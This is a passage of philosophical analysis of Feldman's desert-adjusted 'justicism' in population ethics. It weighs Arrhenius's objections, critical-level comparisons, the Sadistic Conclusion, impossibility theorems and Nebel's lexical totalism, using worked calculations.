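The Repugnant Conclusion says that some Z is better than A if other things are equal. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, by Arrhenius, explains that other things are equal when the populations are roughly equal in everything that might affect their value, apart from how well off each person is. Feldman treats other things as equal when everyone in both worlds deserves 100 units. In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius objects that this holds the wrong thing constant. Feldman's answer relies on the fit-idea, and the fit is perfect in A and terrible in Z, so A and Z are far from equal in the respect that matters most to his answer.

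If Arrhenius is right, Feldman has shown only that a large unjust world is worse than a smaller just one. People who find the Repugnant Conclusion troubling want to know whether Z could be better when justice does not count against it, and that depends on what we hold constant.

| What the two worlds share | People in A | People in Z | Is a large enough Z better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A desert level of 100 | Deserve 100, receive 100 | Deserve 100, receive 1 | No |
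| A perfect fit | Deserve 100, receive 100 | Deserve 1, receive 1 | Yes |
| The same total desert value | Deserve 100, receive 100 | Some deserve 1 and some deserve 100, but all receive 1 | Yes |

Assuming that everyone deserves the same amount helps Feldman only because he sets that amount at 100 units. If everyone in both worlds deserved one unit, each life in Z would contribute 2. The people in A would receive far more than they deserve, which on Feldman's theory is good for the world, but the total value of their ten billion lives would still be finite, so a large enough Z could exceed it (own argument). If everyone in both worlds instead received exactly what they deserved, the people in Z would again deserve only one unit each.

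Arrhenius thinks the worlds should have the same total desert value. The desert value of a life (its value minus its pleasure) is 100 in A, for a total of one trillion. Z has the same total if 51 trillion people deserve one unit of pleasure, another trillion deserve 100, and everyone receives one. The first group then has a desert value of 51 trillion and the second has −50 trillion. But this Z also contains 52 trillion units of pleasure, so it is worth 53 trillion, compared with A's two trillion (own calculation).

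The argument does not need a mixture of lives with positive and negative desert values. In his 2003 paper on Feldman, Arrhenius assumes that desert value changes without jumps. A person who receives one unit of pleasure has a desert value of 1 if they deserve one unit and −50 if they deserve 100. At some level of desert between these two, their desert value must be zero, and their life must contribute only its one unit of pleasure. Arrhenius adds that even if no single life had a desert value of zero, we could combine lives whose positive and negative desert values cancelled out.

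Whatever the details, the result follows because the theory values a world by adding its total pleasure to its total desert value. When two worlds have the same desert value, the one with more pleasure is better, as on plain totalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that justicism implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius's 2003 paper says only that it is "not clear" whether the theory avoids it.

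The caution is justified, because Feldman has a reply. If everyone in Z deserves 100 and receives one, each life there is worth −49, and Z is worse than A on any reading of "other things being equal". The conclusion returns on two of the readings only if many people in Z deserve little. Feldman can repeat that people do not come to deserve so little without a history that changes the example. He can add that people who find Z repugnant imagine ordinary people in it, and that his theory gives the right verdict on that world.

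Feldman might also refuse to separate desert value from pleasure. He told Arrhenius that basic value belongs to the combined state of a person receiving a certain amount while deserving a certain amount. On this view, there may be no separate value of justice to hold equal. But Arrhenius can still define desert value by subtraction, whether or not it is a separate good, so this reply is weaker than the appeal to people's histories. It also doesn't address creatures that are not persons, and neither reply addresses people who are vicious but harmless.

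### Making people deserve less

If Z would be good with less deserving people, would making its people less deserving improve it? Skarsaune extends his island example to a whole society, with a rich class that lives well and a poor class that barely gets by. In this society, we can't change how well off anyone is, but we can change what state television shows so that, over time, the rich become slightly more virtuous and the poor slightly less. Theories based on fit count this as an improvement, and Skarsaune includes Feldman's among them.

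Feldman's figures also allow a simpler case, in which nobody becomes more virtuous (own example). Suppose something corrupts everyone in Z without hurting anyone, so that each person still has one unit of pleasure but now deserves only one instead of 100. The value of each life rises from −49 to 2, and the value of Z rises from −49 billion billion to two billion billion. Z was much worse than A and is now a million times as good, although its people are no happier and are morally much worse. If Feldman's curve is roughly linear up to 100, corrupting them does as much good as raising each person's pleasure from 1 to about 21 while they still deserve 100.

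The philosopher Richard Arneson has suggested that other people may be unable to change what someone deserves. On his account, desert depends on how conscientiously people try to do what they believe is right, but only insofar as this effort comes from their own uncaused free will. Skarsaune points out the unattractive consequence that a conscientious Nazi would deserve more than a man who is spontaneously kind but never thinks about right and wrong. The account also would not fully solve the problem in Z. Outsiders could not reduce what people there deserve, but if everyone in Z freely chose to become less conscientious, Feldman's theory would still count the change as an enormous improvement.

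Arneson also suggests that it is good in itself for people to be deserving. Skarsaune replies that this does not help when one person's loss of desert is another's gain. The suggestion is more relevant to Z, where everyone loses desert. To cancel the improvement, each person's loss would have to count for at least 51 units. The effect on Feldman's theory would depend on how he added this value (own argument). If he gave each person who deserves 100 a bonus of more than 51, the original lives in Z would rise from −49 to more than 2, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. If he instead imposed a penalty of more than 51 on anyone who fell from 100 to 1, a low-desert life would be worth less than −49. Corrupting people would then make Z even worse, and a low-desert world of persons would be bad however many people it had.

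The penalty is the more promising repair, though Feldman would have to stop assigning a value of 2 to such a person's deserved unit of pleasure. He would also have to accept that someone who gets exactly what they deserve can make the world worse by living. Feit and Kershnar already believe this about people who deserve to suffer. But the penalty would apply only to those who now deserve less than they once did, so it would not affect a world of simple creatures that never deserved more than one unit.

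## How justicism compares with other theories of population and the long-term future

Feldman's answer to Parfit is most secure when everyone deserves 100 units of welfare. Because everyone then deserves the same amount, justicism ranks populations by welfare alone. It still ranks them differently from totalism, because it counts people with very little welfare as lowering a population's value. In this respect it resembles critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended.

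### A critical level that comes from desert

A critical level is a positive level of welfare below which an added life does not make the world better. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives the usual formula, which subtracts the critical level from each person's welfare and adds the results. If the level is 20, someone with 50 units contributes 30 and someone with one unit contributes −19.

Feldman's figures work in much the same way. A straight line through his values for receiving one unit and 100 units of pleasure crosses zero at about 20.5 units. If his curve followed that line, each life would be worth about two and a half times the amount by which its welfare exceeded 20.5. Multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change the rankings, so Feldman would rank populations the same way as a critical-level theorist who chose 20.5 (own calculation). The line is only an illustration,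 because on Feldman's actual curve the first unit of pleasure adds just 1, and the curve flattens above 100. A line through Carlson's reading of the graph crosses zero at about 23.

Critical-level theorists have to set the level high enough to avoid versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, but not so high that it rules out adding clearly good lives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Feldman can at least explain why there is a level at all, because people below it get far too little of what they deserve. Arrhenius grants him this. But the explanation does not determine where the level is. If Feldman had valued receiving nothing at −10 instead of −50, a straight line up to 200 would cross zero below 5 units (own calculation), and his principles give no reason to prefer either figure.

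A critical level also leaves a milder version of Parfit's problem. On the straight line, someone who deserves 100 and receives 21 contributes about 1.3, so 1.6 trillion such people would make a better world than the ten billion in A (own calculation). Greaves calls this kind of result the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. It may be easy to accept if life at 21 units is fairly good. But the higher we set the critical level, the more lives worth living we have to count as bad for the world.

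### Stopping Parfit's argument partway

Parfit also reached the Repugnant Conclusion by an argument that does not assume totalism. We start with a happy population and add people who are less happy but have lives worth living, without affecting anyone else. This does not seem to make things worse. We then equalize everyone's welfare at slightly above the new average, which seems to make things better. Repeating these two steps eventually takes us from A to Z.

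Under justicism, the world improves in the early rounds but not in the later ones. Suppose that each round doubles the population by adding people with half the existing level of welfare, then equalizes welfare at just above the average. On the straight line, each of the first four rounds improves the world, and together they turn a population with 100 units each into one 16 times as large with 34 units each. In the fifth round, the newcomers would have only 17 units each. Each newcomer would lower the value of the world by about 9, and equalizing afterwards would not make up the loss (own example).

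So Feldman has to accept that adding people with lives worth living can make things worse. Greaves finds this puzzling at first sight, since the added people are, if anything, glad to be alive and hurt nobody. Feldman's reason is that each newcomer deserves 100 units and will never get most of them. Feit and Kershnar defend the same judgement when they rank an undeserving person who gets nothing above a deserving person who gets very little.

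### The Sadistic Conclusion

If lives worth living can make the world worse, enough of them can make it worse than a life of torment does. Suppose that someone who deserves 100 units suffers terribly, and that this life contributes −1,000. Feldman gives no figure for such a life, but it must be below −50, his value for someone who deserves 100 and receives nothing. Twenty-one people who each deserve 100 units and receive one contribute −1,029 in total. Justicism therefore implies that adding the tormented person is better than adding the 21 others (own calculation).

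This is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding some tormented lives can be better than adding some lives worth living. Arrhenius proves the general case. If *n* tormented people each contribute −*k*, adding them is better than adding more than *kn*/49 of Feldman's badly off people. Giving torment a larger negative value only raises the number of badly off people required. At −1,000 each, ten billion people in torment would make a better world than 205 billion people with muzak and potatoes (own calculation).

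In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) discusses the negative repugnant conclusion, a related result that totalism seems to imply. According to this conclusion, for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives that are very nearly worth living would be worse. Feldman's version is harder to accept because the lives that are collectively worse than the horrible ones are worth living.

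Arrhenius finds this perplexing even from the point of view of desert, since everyone in both groups deserves 100 and the tormented are much further from getting it. Feldman could answer that many smaller injustices can outweigh one great one. He could also use Feit and Kershnar's reply that a life can be good for the person who lives it but bad for the world. That reply is easier to accept in their example, where the alternative is someone who neither enjoys nor suffers anything, than it is here, where the alternative is torment, which is terrible for both the person and the world.

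None of this means that we should harm badly off people. The Sadistic Conclusion is about which people to add, and Feldman's answer to the worry about killing people who are badly off still applies once they exist.

Feldman could avoid implying that adding lives worth living can be worse than adding torment if he gave lives between zero and the critical level a value of zero. Gregory Kavka proposed a critical-level theory of this kind. A large Z would then be worth nothing, so it could not be better than A. But if everyone deserves 100 units, a world in which each person has 15 would be no better than one in which the same people each have 5 (own example). That seems a worse mistake, and Feldman would also have to give up his claim that Z is bad.

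Arrhenius also points out that, because Feldman assigns a value of +2.5 to 10 units of deserved pain, his theory implies that adding people who deserve to suffer, and do, makes the world better. More than 800 billion of them would make a better world than A (own calculation). Arrhenius objects that someone who believes in retribution thinks punished crime is better than unpunished crime, but need not think that crime followed by punishment is good. Feldman sometimes suggests a value of zero for deserved pain, which would remove this problem but would not affect the case of the 21 people above.

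Arrhenius works through both consequences in his dissertation. In his 2003 article, he also finds that justicism has counterintuitive implications beyond the Repugnant Conclusion, and concludes that it is "not convincing as a population axiology".

### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius's dissertation also contains proofs that no theory of population can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions. The simplest uses three:

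- **Quality:** some population of people with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, of people with very low welfare.
- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Quantity:** we can always make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare by having enough additional people, provided their lives are still worth living.

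The proof starts with a population that satisfies the first condition. We lower everyone's welfare slightly and add enough people to make up for it, as the third condition allows. Repeating this step enough times gives an enormous population with very low welfare that is at least as good as the original. If we then make everyone slightly better off, still at a very low level, the second condition implies that the result is better than the original, which contradicts the first condition.

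These conditions concern only welfare and assume that other things are equal. The theorems still apply to justicism, although it also considers desert. If everyone deserves 100, justicism's ranking depends only on welfare, so it has to break one of the conditions, and it breaks the third. On the straight line, someone with 21 units contributes about 1.3 and someone with 20 contributes about −1.2, so no number of people with 20 units can be as good as one person with 21 (own calculation). Feldman cannot object to holding desert fixed, because he does the same when he compares A and Z.

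Another of Arrhenius's theorems doesn't use the third condition, which some philosophers reject. Its conditions include dominance and a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. It also replaces the first condition with a weaker one that rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion (Arrhenius 2011, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*). According to that conclusion, a world of suffering people and vast numbers of people with lives barely worth living can be better than a world of people with excellent lives. If everyone's desert is 100, justicism avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion but implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

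If we instead hold total desert value fixed, as Arrhenius prefers, justicism does not strictly violate the ban on the Sadistic Conclusion, because the 21 people and the tormented person differ in desert value. But it then implies the Repugnant Conclusion and so fails the quality condition. Justicism therefore violates at least one of the theorems' conditions whichever way Feldman holds desert fixed.

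### Other theories

Averagism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without relying on desert. But it implies that one person in constant torture is worse than millions whose torture is slightly milder. Feit and Kershnar reject it because it ranks two people with 20 units each above millions who have just under 20. Justicism avoids both results when everyone deserves the same, because it counts the value of each life separately.

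Diminishing-value theories, which Greaves calls variable value theories, make an additional life count for less when many people already exist. The usual version multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with population size but never exceeds a fixed limit. Nebel objects that the value of adding someone here would depend on how many people live on distant planets. Feldman's version of justicism avoids this objection, but Feit and Kershnar's does not, because its weights diminish.

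Nebel keeps totalism and changes how we measure welfare. In the simplest version, each life has one score for important goods, perhaps friendship and knowledge, and another for trivial goods, perhaps mild pleasures. We add up each score separately, compare populations by their important goods, and use trivial goods only to break ties. If each life in A scores (5, 20) and each life in Z scores (0, 1), ten billion people in A have 50 billion units of important goods, while any number in Z have none (own example). A is therefore better, although no life in Z makes the world worse.

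This theory also deals with the simple creatures that cause trouble for Feldman. Nebel's example of Z is a vast population of oysters or newborn infants with short, mildly pleasant lives, and what they deserve makes no difference. Nebel also wants a solution that covers McTaggart's comparison of one excellent life with a much longer, barely pleasant one, but justicism does not cover it. If both people deserve 100, the life with more total pleasure has the higher value on Feldman's curve, and a barely pleasant life will have more if it is long enough (own argument).

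On the simple version of Nebel's approach, the smallest gain in important goods outweighs any loss of trivial ones. Nebel thinks this is too extreme and develops a less rigid ordering. Another worry is that a vast population could still outweigh A if each person had a tiny amount of the important goods. Nebel replies that some important goods may not come in tiny amounts. A life might have to be sufficiently autonomous or meaningful before its autonomy or meaning counts at all.

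The table compares these theories, using the simple version of Nebel's and assuming for justicism that everyone deserves 100. The entry for Nebel's theory in the last column is the author's own.

| Theory | Is a large enough Z better than A? | Does it imply the Sadistic Conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism with a single score | Yes | No |
| Averagism | No | Yes |
| Diminishing value, usual version | No | Yes |
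| Critical level | No | Yes |
| Justicism | No | Yes |
| Nebel's totalism | No | No |

Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Some, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö, think the arguments for it are stronger than our intuition against it. They add that we cannot imagine billions of billions of people, and may picture life in Z as worse than it is. One suggestion is that a life barely worth living may not be much different from a normal privileged life today. This would be awkward for Feldman, because if our own lives were like those in Z and we deserved 100 units, each of us would make the world worse by living (own argument).

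### Very large futures

These differences matter most when the future population is enormous. Suppose 10¹⁵ people (a million billion) will live in the future. The table gives the value of three possible futures (own calculation from Feldman's figures).

| Each person deserves | Each person receives | Total pleasure | Value under justicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | −4.9 × 10¹⁶ |
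| 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A future without people is worth zero. Totalism therefore ranks all three futures above extinction, while justicism ranks the second one below it, even though everyone in that future has a life worth living.

Small uncertainties about Feldman's curve also have very large effects when added up over so many people. If all 10¹⁵ people deserve 100 and receive 21, their future is worth about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ on the straight line, but about −4.5 × 10¹⁵ on the line through Carlson's reading (own calculation). Whether it is better that these people exist than that nobody does therefore depends on how we read a graph by eye.

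Feldman restricts his theory to finite populations, which matters here too because simple addition no longer works if the future contains infinitely many people. In the notes to *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, he refers readers to then-unpublished work by Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan on extending this kind of theory to infinite cases.

It is not clear that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should decide which theory we use for questions about population and the long-term future. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, start from formal proofs that we can avoid it only by giving up something else. Greaves describes choosing a theory as choosing which intuition we are least unwilling to give up. Someone who thinks the Sadistic Conclusion is worse than the Repugnant Conclusion has a reason to prefer plain totalism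 to justicism.

We may not need to choose between population theories to make some practical decisions. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* suggests that, given the facts about climate change, all population theories might favor the same policy, though the theoretical puzzles would remain. In an example from Arrhenius, an energy policy would slightly benefit people alive now but cause misery for future people. Without the policy, the same number of different people would live very good lives. Totalism, averagism and critical-level theories all reject the policy, and so does justicism if everyone deserves the same (own argument).

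The theories are much less likely to agree about policies that would greatly increase the number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Totalists think each such person makes the future better. Justicists think this depends on what these people would deserve, and if each would deserve 100 units, justicists should hope that they never exist.
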